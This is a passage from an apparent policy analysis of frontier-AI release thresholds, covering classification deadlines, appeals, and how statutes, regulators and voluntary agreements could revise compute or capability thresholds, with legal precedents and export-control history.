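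The agreement also has to cover missed deadlines for classifying an update. If the update automatically counted as minor, a developer could gain by answering questions slowly. If it automatically counted as a frontier release, the developer would be penalized for the evaluators' lack of staff. The parties could pause the countdown while the developer still has information to provide, and otherwise allow the update to be released as minor once the deadline passes.

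The developer could appeal, but the ruling should stand in the meantime. Otherwise, every developer would appeal to gain time. If customers later found that a "minor" update was far more capable than it had seemed in testing, the panel could raise the baseline for future comparisons. The panel would penalize the developer only for concealing something.

### Changing the thresholds

Legislators can write the threshold into a statute, which gives it democratic legitimacy and makes it harder to challenge in court. But amending a statute takes a lot of time and political effort, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis from the legal research group LawAI. California's SB 53 sets its threshold in statute, and the agency that reviews its definitions each year can only recommend changes to the legislature.

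The EU's AI Act gives more power to a regulator, the European Commission, which may amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks as technology changes, for instance when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The final version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have let an agency reset the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. As computing got cheaper, models well above the compute threshold could have fallen outside the law because they cost too little to train.

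American regulators act faster than legislators but still slowly compared with AI development. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them, and LawAI estimates that this takes several months to several years. The final rule then usually waits another 30 to 60 days before taking effect, and White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. At the public index's recent pace of 14 points a year, the best models would gain nearly three five-point steps in a year. An agency can skip parts of the rulemaking process for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on chip exports to China. Congress could also set shorter deadlines.

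US courts now give agencies less room to interpret vague laws. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower weren't small, but the court deferred to the department's reasonable interpretation. Since the Supreme Court's Loper Bright decision in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to such interpretations. A developer could therefore ask a court to decide that its update wasn't a "frontier release", unless Congress had clearly authorized an agency to define the term. Even then, permission to update a compute threshold might not let the agency switch to a capability index.

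American export controls on supercomputers show why that matters. In the 1990s the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and LawAI writes that for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

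Automatic indexing avoids repeated votes. A compute threshold could rise tenfold every two years, and a step rule updates itself because each frontier release sets a new baseline. Similarly, under American chemical law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances already made in the country, and any substance not on it is new. But a formula continues to apply even after its measure has stopped working, so somebody still needs the power to replace it.

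The parties to a voluntary agreement could revise the thresholds by consent. Requiring unanimity would let any one party keep an outdated threshold that suited it, while majority voting would let several developers set a threshold that caught a rival's next model. A 24-week delay before changes took effect would make both harder, because developers would know less about which of their models a change would affect.

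A fixed threshold would soon count almost every release or miss important ones, but developers plan training runs months ahead and can't do so sensibly if the threshold changes often. A published formula could adjust the numbers, and the parties could review the choice of measure every six months. If a test stopped distinguishing between models, the panel could replace it for new releases before the next review. A developer already waiting should finish its wait under the old rule, because otherwise each revision would reopen the panel's earlier rulings.
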